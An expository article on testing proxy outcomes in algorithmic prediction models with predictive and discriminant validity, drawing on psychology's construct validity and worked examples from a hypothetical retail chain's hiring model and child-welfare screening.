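# Predictive and discriminant validity as tests for proxy outcomes in algorithmic prediction models

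## Proxy outcomes and why accuracy on them is not enough

Psychologists use predictive validity and discriminant validity to judge whether a test measures what its makers intend. Researchers have begun to apply the same standards to the statistical prediction models that help hospitals pick patients for extra care, judges decide on bail and employers sort applicants. Many of these models predict a proxy, some other outcome that was recorded, because nobody has a record of the outcome their users care about.

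A hypothetical retail chain receives thousands of applications a year for sales jobs. It wants to know which applicants would do the job well, but its files don't contain that information. It does have the résumés of past hires, each with a rating of "good" or "not good" that a manager gave after the first year, so it fits a model to these records. The model identifies which résumé features went with good ratings and gives each new applicant a number between 0 and 1.

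Doing the job well is the *construct*, which the model is meant to predict but nobody can observe directly. The manager's rating is the *proxy outcome*, or label, which the model learns to predict instead. The number the model returns is the *score*. The chain probably keeps other records on the same people, such as whether they met their sales target or stayed for two years. Any record that was not part of the training label can serve as a *reference outcome* for checking the score.

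Real employers make similar substitutions. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes manager reviews as a frequent stand-in for future job performance. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), which reviews the public claims of 18 companies selling automated assessments of job applicants, gives annual review scores and sales revenue as examples of what such a product might predict. Problems arise when people forget that they made a substitution. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with the variable that stands in for it, and that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between the two. Once the retail chain calls its model "the performance model", the mismatch becomes hard to discuss.

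### What a held-out test compares

The standard check on a prediction model is to hold out some of the files, perhaps 30%, fit the model to the rest, and measure how closely its scores match the outcomes in the held-out files. This is sensible because a flexible enough model can more or less memorise its training files, and testing it on other files reveals that.

But the held-out files contain managers' ratings, just as the training files do. If managers rate unfairly, they rate unfairly in both piles, and a model that reproduces the unfairness gets credit for it. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, makes the general point: the usual performance measures show how well an algorithm predicts the outcome in the evaluation data, and when that outcome is a proxy they can mislead about everything else. (The files also cover only people the chain hired,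 a separate difficulty that goes by the name of selective labels.)

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two steps that developers usually treat as one. In the measurement step, someone decides which recorded data will represent the construct. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict those data. Held-out data can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, because that would require data on the construct itself. If developers had such data, they would have trained the model on them.

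Coston recounts how St. George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned, from earlier admissions decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to catch benefit fraud, but fraud depends on intent, so the department used inaccurate claims as its proxy outcome, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) identifies labels that record a human judgment, such as managers' assessments and customers' ratings, as perhaps the most important way bias enters an algorithm.

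### Correlation, AUC and base rate

Three quantities come up whenever someone compares a score with an outcome.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose one manager rates four employees 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates the same employees 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both sets of ratings average 2.5. Multiplying the two ratings' distances from that average for each employee and adding up the products gives 3. Perfect agreement would have given 5, so the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6. (In general, the divisor is the square root of the product of the two sets' sums of squared distances, which are both 5 here.)

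*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's job performance, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. So a good deal of a rating depends on who gives it. Even a higher correlation would not show that ratings measure performance accurately, because managers who share a prejudice will also agree with each other.

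*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", suits outcomes that either happen or do not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A perfect ranking earns 1 and a coin flip 0.5. Here are six employees from the chain's held-out files:

| Employee | Score | Manager's rating | Sales target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | good | missed |
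| B | 0.8 | good | missed |
| C | 0.7 | not good | met |
| D | 0.5 | good | met |
| E | 0.4 | not good | missed |
| F | 0.2 | not good | missed |

Three employees have good ratings and three do not, which makes nine pairs. The score ranks the well-rated employee higher in every pair except D and C, so its AUC for the rating is 8/9, or 0.89, which would satisfy the chain. For the sales target, the score ranks four of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.5. Six employees are too few to support a conclusion, but the calculation is the same for sixty thousand, and the chain would not discover the lower AUC unless someone calculated it.

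The *base rate* is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs. In the table, it is 50% for good ratings and 33% for the sales target. When the base rate is far from 50%, accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be high even if a model doesn't distinguish between cases. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 13% of the children whose cases the child welfare agency investigated were placed outside the home within two years. A program that always predicted "no placement" would be correct for about 87% of these children, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it gives every child the same score.

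Base rates also complicate comparisons between outcomes. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people who go on to have an outcome and 20% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, it flags 60 of the 100 who have the outcome and 180 of the 900 who do not, so a quarter of its flags are correct. If the base rate is 1% instead, it flags 6 of 10 and 198 of 990, and about 3% of its flags are correct. The correlation between flag and outcome drops from 0.28 to 0.10, while the AUC stays at 0.7. A score should therefore correlate less with a rare reference outcome than with a common proxy, even if it separates people with and without each outcome equally well.

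### When a better model is worse

Suppose now that most of the chain's managers work days and give higher ratings to the people they see. Whether an applicant can work the day shift then helps predict the rating. A data scientist who adds day-shift availability to the model will see the held-out AUC rise and reasonably report an improvement. But if day-shift workers sell no more than night-shift workers, the new model is worse at finding good salespeople.

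Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a general version of this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Their theorem compares a model trained to predict a proxy from some set of features with a larger model that adds one more feature. If the larger model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with the true outcome among people who are alike on the original features, the smaller model predicts the true outcome at least as well, measured by average squared error. In simple linear cases, this happens when the extra feature is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

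Their main illustration is arrest as a proxy for crime. They simulated people whose arrests depend both on their behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood, then compared a model that uses only past arrests with one that also uses neighbourhood. The larger model always predicted future arrests better, but it predicted future behaviour worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. In that case, if two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily patrolled area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up that record. The larger model still rates this person as the higher risk, because they are more likely to be arrested again even though they are less likely to offend.

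The pattern also appeared in data on 25,918 real felony arrest cases, but only under some assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending because it is not observed. The arrest example therefore shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often it does. Their second example relies less on assumptions. Using a synthetic copy of patient records from a well-known study of a health algorithm, they trained two models to predict future medical costs, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out demographics and past spending. They counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have enrolled in a care programme. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. A record of at least three chronic diseases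 is still a proxy for medical need, but a much closer one than medical costs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if a proxy differs from the truth only by random error, unrelated to anything in the model, the usual advice to give the model more information still holds. Careless ratings by a manager therefore do less harm, in this respect, than ratings that consistently apply the wrong standard. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, found a consistent error among managers at a large retail chain. In data on 30,000 management-track employees, women received higher performance ratings than men but substantially lower ratings for "potential", and then outperformed male colleagues who had the same potential rating. A model trained to predict potential ratings at that company could have scored very well on held-out data while ranking women too low.

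A fairness audit does not necessarily catch bias in a proxy outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company almost identical to the invented one above, which predicts performance reviews from résumés and compares its results across demographic groups on held-out data. Because the comparison uses the same reviews, the model can pass while inheriting any bias they contain. Fawkes and colleagues also examined 14 benchmark datasets commonly used in fairness research and judged that about seven in ten had this kind of proxy problem.

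There is some evidence that predictive performance influences which outcomes model builders choose. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose what to predict. The interviewees often tolerated doubts about validity, but several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. Another set out to predict health complications of diabetes through a heart-related outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function, which was easier partly because the model's inputs included biomarkers closely tied to its definition. That project only aimed to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee said a clinical tool would call for more care. Still, a high AUC may partly reflect the choice of an outcome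 that is easy to predict.

### The Oracle Test

The "Oracle Test" is a simple way to separate concerns about prediction from concerns about the proxy. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed it while working on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that helps child-abuse hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of placement outside the home within two years if the agency investigates. In the test, people imagine an oracle that predicts these placements with perfect accuracy and consider which of their concerns would remain.

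They found that many concerns would remain even if an oracle predicted placement perfectly. Placement may be only a proxy for severe maltreatment or neglect, and racial differences in who gets reported and investigated could make it a closer proxy for some groups than for others. The decision may also properly depend on things other than placement risk. The oracle gives no reasons for its predictions, and it does not show whether help for the family would have changed the outcome. The first concern bears most directly on the label, while the last two would remain even with a flawless label. Guerdan and colleagues, who recommend the test to other developers, observe that the remaining concerns often involve measurement and validity, since the oracle eliminates prediction error.

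When the Allegheny researchers rebuilt their model with more flexible methods, the AUC for placement rose to 0.80, from 0.74 for a copy of the original. That is a considerable gain and brings the model somewhat closer to the oracle, whose AUC would be 1, but it does not address a concern that would remain even with the oracle. The researchers had chosen placement carefully. They considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and they also favored it because hotline staff do not make placement decisions, which lowered the risk that the tool would bring about the outcomes it predicted.

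For the retail chain, the oracle would predict every manager's rating, including its favouritism toward the day shift. The chain would see that it had a problem, but not how big the problem was, because a thought experiment contains no data. Outcome cross-validation can provide data by training a model on one proxy outcome and evaluating it on several others. A test of predictive validity checks whether the score also predicts outcomes that ought to go with doing the job well, such as meeting a sales target. A test of discriminant validity checks whether the score tracks something else, such as who works days, more closely than any real connection with good work would justify.

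## How the two tests were carried from psychology to prediction models

Psychologists faced the retail chain's problem long before anyone fitted a model to personnel files. An intelligence test should measure intelligence, but nobody has a separate record of how intelligent people are. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), committee members Cronbach and Meehl explained how to validate a test when there is no authoritative measure to compare it with.

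### Validation without a criterion

The usual method used a *criterion*, an independent measure of what the tester wanted to know. The investigator gave people the test, obtained the criterion for the same people and computed the correlation between the two. If the criterion was obtained after the test, the result was evidence of predictive validity. For example, an employer may use a block test because its scores predict something that matters on the job, even though the employer has no interest in whether applicants can manipulate blocks.

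Checking a test against a criterion works as long as everyone accepts the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who thinks that counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots might be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it isn't obvious which should be the standard for the other. Looking for a better criterion doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to validate that one too.

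Cronbach and Meehl proposed instead to write down what the construct should and should not be related to, and then check the whole pattern. They called these expected relations a *nomological network*. It links the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. In their example, which uses made-up figures, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, anxiety becomes more plausible. If its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, ambition becomes less so. These negligible correlations are an early example of discriminant validity, a term Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959.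 They also introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a grid of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

Correlations can also set limits on how much of a test's variation reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, then at least 36% is relevant. Cronbach and Meehl called this lower limit tentative, because the test and the puzzle may have something other than creativity in common. Even if they don't, the two correlations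 show only that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variation.

Psychologists have praised this approach more than they have used it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow the advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Anyone who borrows the method for prediction models will probably not find a well-tested procedure.

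### Whether correlations are enough

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They objected to defining validity in terms of correlations.

A bathroom scale illustrates the objection. Its readings correlate with height, predict trouser length and have little to do with eye colour, so as a measure of height it would do fairly well on both tests. But the scale responds to weight, so its reading goes up when someone gains ten kilos without getting taller.

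This seems right as an account of what validity is. Correlations can still help researchers find out whether a measure is valid, since they can be evidence of a cause. Cronbach and Meehl also thought that data could lead people to adopt an interpretation of a test but never prove it correct. The practical disagreement is about what validation research should study. Borsboom and colleagues want it to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also proposes separating the evaluation of a scientific theory from the validation of a test.

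The advice to study the process makes sense for a proxy outcome. The retail chain can find out how its managers decide on a rating, for example how often they watch an employee at work and whether they look at the sales figures first.

The causal definition fits the model's score less well. The model calculates the score before the applicant has sold anything, so future performance cannot cause it. An ability that the applicant already has could cause it, by shaping both the résumé and the later work. In Guerdan and colleagues' diagrams of how such data arise, sometimes the predictors influence the outcome, and sometimes an unobserved condition, such as a disease, produces the medical history that a model uses to predict the condition. A model might fail the causal definition and still pick the right applicants, just as a weather forecast can be accurate even though the later weather did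 not cause it.

### From test scores to model scores

Jacobs and Wallach brought the psychologists' vocabulary to computer scientists in 2021, along with ideas from political science and education. They distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, including predictive and discriminant validity. They say that a reference outcome for predictive validity must not already be incorporated in the measure. It can come before or after the construct, so a patient's present health could be used to check a score for future care needs. They also regard predictive validity as evidence more of a measure's usefulness than of its meaning. This calls for caution, because people who run the test on a prediction model usually want to learn what the score means.

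Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, use the same terms to help agencies decide whether to build a predictive tool at all. They propose questions for an agency to deliberate over before deployment. The agency would start from what it would ask an oracle about the future, then compare that with the outcomes in its records and consider for which people the two are likely to differ. Coston and colleagues define predictive validity more narrowly than Jacobs and Wallach do, including only outcomes that occur after the measurement.

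In 2023, Guerdan and colleagues recommended outcome cross-validation as one way to check a proxy. This procedure tests a model trained on one outcome against other outcomes, which should be ones that experts consider reasonable proxies for the same construct. A child welfare agency might have records of whether an investigation substantiated the allegation, whether the family qualified for services, whether someone reported the child again, and whether the child entered foster care or a hospital. If a model trained on one of these predicts the others well, that is some evidence for the proxy. The two validity tests are special cases of this procedure. Predictive validity uses a reference outcome known to be related to the construct, while discriminant validity uses one that is conceptually distinct from it. According to Guerdan and colleagues, researchers in education, criminal justice, child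 welfare and healthcare had independently used the procedure.

Cronbach and Meehl described a case in psychology that closely resembles checking a prediction model against reference outcomes. Psychologists had derived one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Other studies then found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and students who later dropped out of high school. In today's terms, the diagnosis was the label, and the shootings, acting careers and dropping out were reference outcomes. Hunting accidents would be a poor definition of the construct, but clinicians who knew the scale expected the hunters to score high, so the finding gave the scale slight support.

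| Psychological testing | Prediction model | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, such as proneness to anxiety | Construct | Doing the job well |
| Answers to test items | Inputs | Résumé features |
| Scoring key | Fitted model | Formula that turns a résumé into a number |
| Test score | Score | Number between 0 and 1 |
| Criterion used to build the test | Proxy outcome, or label | Manager's rating |
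| Criterion used to check the test | Reference outcome | Meeting the sales target |
| Irrelevant influence, such as a habit of answering "probably true" | *Nuisance factor* | Favouritism toward the day shift |

Researchers have applied the same ideas in other parts of machine learning. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply construct validity to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. A benchmark score often stands in for a broader ability, such as reasoning, much as a manager's rating stands in for good work. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) covers social measures computed from numerical representations of text. It recommends discriminant evidence as a primary check because these measures may track only topic or style. It recommends predictive evidence as a complement.

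### The label and the score can differ in validity

In the table, "criterion" corresponds to two different things. A psychologist can write a test without fitting it to any criterion, but a model of this kind is always fitted to a label. There are then two imperfect measures of the construct, the label and the score, and one may be better than the other.

Suppose the chain's ratings are the sum of two unrelated parts that vary equally, good work and favouritism toward the day shift. Each part then correlates 0.71 with the ratings (1 divided by the square root of 2). One data scientist trains a model on the ratings, using inputs that measure exactly how well people work but contain no information about their shifts. Her model's scores correlate 0.71 with the ratings and 1 with good work. A colleague trains a model on the same ratings, using inputs that identify people's shifts but contain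 no information about their work. His model's scores also correlate 0.71 with the ratings, but 0 with good work. The two models would predict held-out ratings equally well.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "bootstraps" effect for cases where a measure becomes more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first took an interest in thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and now they trust the thermometer over their hands. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgments, but by 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists doubted the teachers. Similarly, a model trained on many managers' ratings can become more accurate than the ratings themselves, if the managers' errors are random rather than consistent.

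A test run on the score is therefore indirect evidence about the label. If the score fails to predict sales, the résumés may contain too little about selling. If it succeeds, the inputs may have left out whatever was wrong with the ratings. The chain can get more direct evidence by comparing the ratings with sales. Of the six employees in the held-out files described earlier, one of the three with good ratings met the sales target, and so did one of the three without. If that pattern held in a larger sample, the chain would have reason to suspect the ratings and not just the model.

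### Three definitions of discriminant validity

Guerdan and colleagues require predictions to be uncorrelated with a conceptually distinct outcome. Jacobs and Wallach require measurements of two constructs to correlate only as far as the constructs themselves are related. Coston, in the 2026 paper on falsification, requires an algorithm to predict the intended outcomes better than impermissible ones, which would be wrong to target for ethical or practical reasons. The literature has not always distinguished these standards. Coston and colleagues first describe discriminant validity as a test of concepts that should be unrelated, and later in the same paper as a test of a concept that is "related but theoretically different".

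One of Coston's examples is a tool for diagnosing depression that might really be picking up anxiety. The two often occur together but may call for different treatment. Suppose that in one clinic they correlate 0.6, and that careful interviews later establish how depressed and how anxious each patient was. The following table compares four possible scores. (Coston compares prediction errors on yes-or-no outcomes; correlations are simpler and are enough to show the differences.)

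| What the score reflects | Correlation with depression | Correlation with anxiety | No correlation | Only as far as related | Better on intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression only | 1.00 | 0.60 | fails | passes | passes |
| Two parts depression, one part anxiety | 0.96 | 0.81 | fails | fails | passes |
| Equal parts of both | 0.89 | 0.89 | fails | fails | fails |
| Depression minus what it shares with anxiety | 0.80 | 0.00 | passes | fails | passes |

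A perfect measure of depression fails the no-correlation standard, while the score in the last row passes even though it gives an anxious patient a lower number than an equally depressed patient who is calm. The standard makes sense when two constructs are unrelated, and Jacobs and Wallach include it as a special case. For related constructs, too little correlation can be as suspicious as too much. They give the example of socioeconomic status in the United States, which is somewhat related to gender and more closely to race. It would be a bad sign if a measure of it correlated perfectly with gender or not at all with race. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar point about intelligence tests. Test makers choose items partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect.

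Jacobs and Wallach's standard gives the right answer in all four rows, and it seems the best account of what discriminant validity means. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to know the correlation between depression and anxiety, which is 0.6 here. Random error makes it harder still. If random error halves both of the equal-parts score's correlations, the score will correlate 0.45 with depression and 0.45 with anxiety. A clinic that compares the score's correlation with anxiety to 0.6 will see nothing wrong. But a score that reflected only depression and random error, and correlated 0.45 with depression, should correlate only about 0.27 with anxiety (0.6 times 0.45).

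Coston's standard doesn't require anyone to know how closely the constructs are related, but it accepts a score that is one-third anxiety. It also requires a decent record of the intended outcome. If the clinic's record of depression correlated only 0.5 with actual depression, even a perfect depression score would fail, because it would predict anxiety better than it predicted the record. Coston explicitly requires the permissible outcomes to reflect the intended target better than the impermissible one does.

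Coston's standard also rules out useless scores, whereas the no-correlation standard needs a separate test of predictive validity to do this. A random number, for example, is uncorrelated with anxiety and so meets the no-correlation standard, but it fails Coston's because it doesn't predict depression better than it predicts anxiety.

### From a successful prediction to a suitable proxy

The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts foster-care placement, found that its scores also identified children at higher risk of hospital treatment for injuries. Coston and colleagues quote them as concluding that the risk of placement was "a reasonable proxy for child harm". The data supply only some of the premises that such an inference needs.

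1. *The score predicts the reference outcome.* The data can establish this on their own, given enough cases.

2. *The reference outcome is not already part of the label or the inputs.* Someone who knows how the records came about can check this. If the chain's rating form has a box for sales figures, a score trained on ratings will predict sales partly because sales went into the ratings.

3. *The reference outcome reflects the construct.* This requires outside knowledge. Some injuries result from maltreatment and many do not, and a file that records only the hospital visit cannot show which are which. Doctors may know, or researchers who have studied such cases.

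4. *The score predicts the reference outcome because of the construct.* This also requires outside knowledge, because a nuisance factor can affect both outcomes. Suppose the chain uses an "employee of the month" award as its reference outcome, and the award is half favouritism and half luck. If the ratings are half favouritism and half good work, as before, they will correlate 0.5 with the award even though good work has no influence on who wins it.

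5. *The success says something about the label.* The data can help here, through a direct comparison of the label with the reference outcome or through models trained on other labels. Someone still has to judge whether the inputs could explain the result.

6. *The relation also holds for the people the model will score.* Because of selective labels, whether the same relation would hold among applicants the chain turned away is partly a matter of assumption.

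7. *The relation is strong enough for the intended use.* No correlation settles this by itself. It depends on what mistakes cost and on what other proxies are available, so a proxy might be adequate for offering families help and inadequate for taking children away from them.

Premises 3 and 4 are probably the most important, and more data of the same kind does little to support either. A discriminant test helps with premise 4 if someone can name the nuisance factor and has a record that reflects it. Very different reference outcomes also help. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions of dissimilar criteria because it is harder to find another explanation that fits them all. The chain would learn more from sales figures and customer complaints together than from two awards given by the same managers.

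Even if all seven premises are plausible, the argument gives a reason to believe the conclusion but does not prove it. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, and Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory that led to the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. If the chain's score doesn't predict who stays for two years, the ratings may be bad, good salespeople may leave early for better jobs, or the chain may have looked at too few people. Cronbach and Meehl thought a test's developer could reasonably bet on any of these explanations and continue the research, but they advised users to treat essentially negative evidence from a proper investigation as a reason not to use the test.

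### Other checks on a model

Testing a model on held-out data or at a new site changes the people but keeps the outcome the same. If a placement model from Allegheny County also predicts placements in another county, that is useful evidence of *external validity*. But the model could predict placements equally well in both counties even if placement is a poor proxy for maltreatment in both. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes external validity, which concerns generalisation across populations, from construct validity, which concerns generalisation across ways of measuring a construct. It also acknowledges that the distinction can blur. If a study checks a model against a new outcome in a new county, a bad result won't show whether the change of outcome or the change of population was responsible.

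*Convergent validity* is similar to predictive validity, but researchers test it by comparing a measure with other measures of the same construct, ideally ones already validated, rather than with something related to the construct, such as a likely consequence. Hospital treatment for an injury could serve in either test, depending on whether one regards it as a crude measure of maltreatment or as one of its effects. In both tests, agreement can mislead if the two measures have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS treats a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but this agreement would provide no information about crimes that never led to an arrest.

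Fairness metrics usually compare groups of people on one outcome, while a discriminant test compares several outcomes for the same people. For example, an admissions office might run a fairness check to see whether its model predicts grades equally well for men and women, and a discriminant test to see whether the model predicts an applicant's gender as well as it predicts grades. Coston emphasises that the discriminant test is not a fairness metric and that it avoids disputes over which metric should be equal across groups. Developers often respond to a fairness gap by retraining the model with a penalty for unequal treatment, but if a model fails a discriminant test and more data doesn't change the result, Coston advises them to reconsider what they chose to predict before they adjust the model.

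## Predictive validity: does the score predict related outcomes it was not trained on?

If the retail chain's model picks out people who do the job well, applicants with high scores should later meet their sales targets more often and draw fewer complaints, even though the model had no data on either. A test of predictive validity checks whether they do. Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as always a matter of degree, so the test should measure how well the score predicts these outcomes compared with a baseline.

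### Timing

Cronbach and Meehl used the term *predictive validity* only when the criterion was measured after the test. When both were measured at about the same time, they called it *concurrent validity*. For a score based on a résumé, an employee's first-year sales would be predictive evidence, while a trial shift in the week of the application would be concurrent evidence. The chain gets the result of a trial shift almost at once, but that result is weaker evidence of how well the score predicts next year's work, which is what the chain wants it for.

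Scores calculated after the outcomes have occurred can still provide predictive evidence. The chain can score the résumés of people it hired five years ago and compare the scores with those employees' later sales, provided the model uses only what the chain knew when each person applied. If someone has since added a promotion to the files, the model has information about the outcome and will seem more accurate than it is.

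Jacobs and Wallach's looser definition also includes "upstream" reference outcomes, which come before the construct or help cause it. The chain might learn from a staff survey that some employees grew up helping in a family shop, and check whether those employees have higher scores. A good result wouldn't show that the score can predict the future, because this check involves no forecasting. Upstream outcomes also need more care than later ones, because a prediction model's inputs are mostly facts about a person's past and may already include the outcome, perhaps under another name.

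### Running the test

Someone who runs the outcome cross-validation that Guerdan and colleagues recommend would go through five steps.

1. *Name the construct.* "Doing the job well" is too vague, because almost any record could count for or against it. "Selling to customers and treating them properly during the first two years" is better. It makes sales and complaints relevant and leaves out whether the employee gets on with the manager.

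2. *List the related outcomes before looking at any results.* For each outcome, the list should give the expected direction and a reason for expecting it. An analyst who tries twenty records that have nothing to do with the score has a 64% chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" relation at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the records are independent). It is then easy to think of a reason why that record was relevant all along. The list should also exclude outcomes that already fed into the label.

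3. *Train a model on one proxy outcome.* This will usually be the label that the organisation already uses or plans to use.

4. *Evaluate the model on every outcome in the list.* The analyst should use the same held-out people each time, so that differences between outcomes don't come from differences between groups of people.

5. *Train a model directly on each of the other outcomes and compare.* These models should have the same inputs. They give an idea of how well anyone could predict each outcome from the information available.

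The results form a grid, with a row for each training label and a column for each evaluation outcome. Here are invented AUCs for the retail chain:

| Trained on | Manager's rating | Met sales target | Stayed two years | No complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rating | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Met sales target | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Stayed two years | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
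| No complaints | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The diagonal, from 0.78 to 0.63, contains the ordinary held-out tests. The chain would normally see only the 0.78.

It is fairer to compare models within a column than along a row, because some outcomes are harder to predict from résumés than others. In the top row, the rating model's AUC falls from 0.78 for ratings to 0.54 for complaints, but even the model trained directly on complaints reaches only 0.63, because résumés contain little information about who will annoy customers. For complaints, the rating model achieves 0.04 of the 0.13 that the direct model gains over chance (an AUC of 0.5), or about 31%, while the sales model achieves 0.10, or about 77%. For sales targets, the rating model achieves 0.08 of the direct model's 0.20 gain, or 40%.

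These numbers would be a reason for the chain to consider using sales as its label. But the choice is still unclear, because the rating model predicts who stays for two years better than the sales model does. Managers may be able to recognise workers who are likely to stay. Or they may favour the day shift, where people stay longer because the hours are better. The AUC of 0.61 fits both explanations equally well.

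Another model can outperform a direct model when the direct model has few cases of the outcome to learn from. If only forty past employees drew a complaint, a model trained on a more common related outcome may predict complaints better than one trained on complaints. Small samples also make the evaluation uncertain. If 50 of 200 held-out employees drew complaints, the 95% margin of error around an AUC of 0.54 is about ±0.09. The rating model could then be useless for predicting complaints, or as good as the direct model.

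### Imperfect reference outcomes

A reference outcome usually depends a good deal on luck. One salesperson might miss the target because of roadworks outside the shop, and another might meet it because of a single large order. Random errors like these make the score look less predictive than it is.

Psychologists call the share of a measure's variation that is not random error its *reliability*. One way to estimate it is to measure the same thing twice and correlate the results. If the errors in the score and the reference outcome are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then

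observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the reference outcome).

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904. A correlation is the covariance of two measures, which is the extent to which they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Unrelated errors leave the covariance unchanged, because they are as likely to push the two measures in opposite directions as in the same one, but they increase the standard deviations. If half of a measure's variance is error, its standard deviation is √2 times what it would be without the error, so the correlation shrinks to 1/√2, or 71%, of its true value.

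Suppose the true correlation between a score and a reference outcome is 0.60, the score has a reliability of 0.8, and the reference outcome has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.60 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. For the same true correlation, the observed correlation would be about 0.51 if the reference outcome had a reliability of 0.9, and 0.24 if it had a reliability of 0.2.

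This is why the test can't have a fixed passing threshold. If the chain required an observed correlation of at least 0.40, it would reject this score when the reference outcome had a reliability of 0.5. It would accept a worse score, with a true correlation of only 0.50, if the reference outcome had a reliability of 0.9, because the observed correlation would then be 0.42. There is also no single true correlation to aim for. Good work is only one of several reasons people stay in a job for two years, so even a perfect measure of it would correlate moderately with staying.

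AUCs shrink in a similar way. If half of all employees truly meet a standard, and the records are wrong at random for one employee in five, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 will appear to have an AUC of 0.68. But errors in the evaluation records reduce every model's lead over chance by the same proportion, here by 40%. That is another reason to compare models within a column of the grid. (Errors in the training records are a different matter, since they can make a direct model worse.)

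An analyst who knows the reliabilities can reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root of their product. In the example, dividing 0.38 by 0.63 gives back the 0.60. The correction requires accurate reliability estimates. If the analyst took the reference outcome's reliability to be 0.3 when it was really 0.5, the result would be 0.77. The correction also accounts only for random error. Favouritism toward the day shift, a nuisance factor, could affect both the score and the reference outcome. It would then raise the observed correlation, and dividing by a number below 1 would raise it further.

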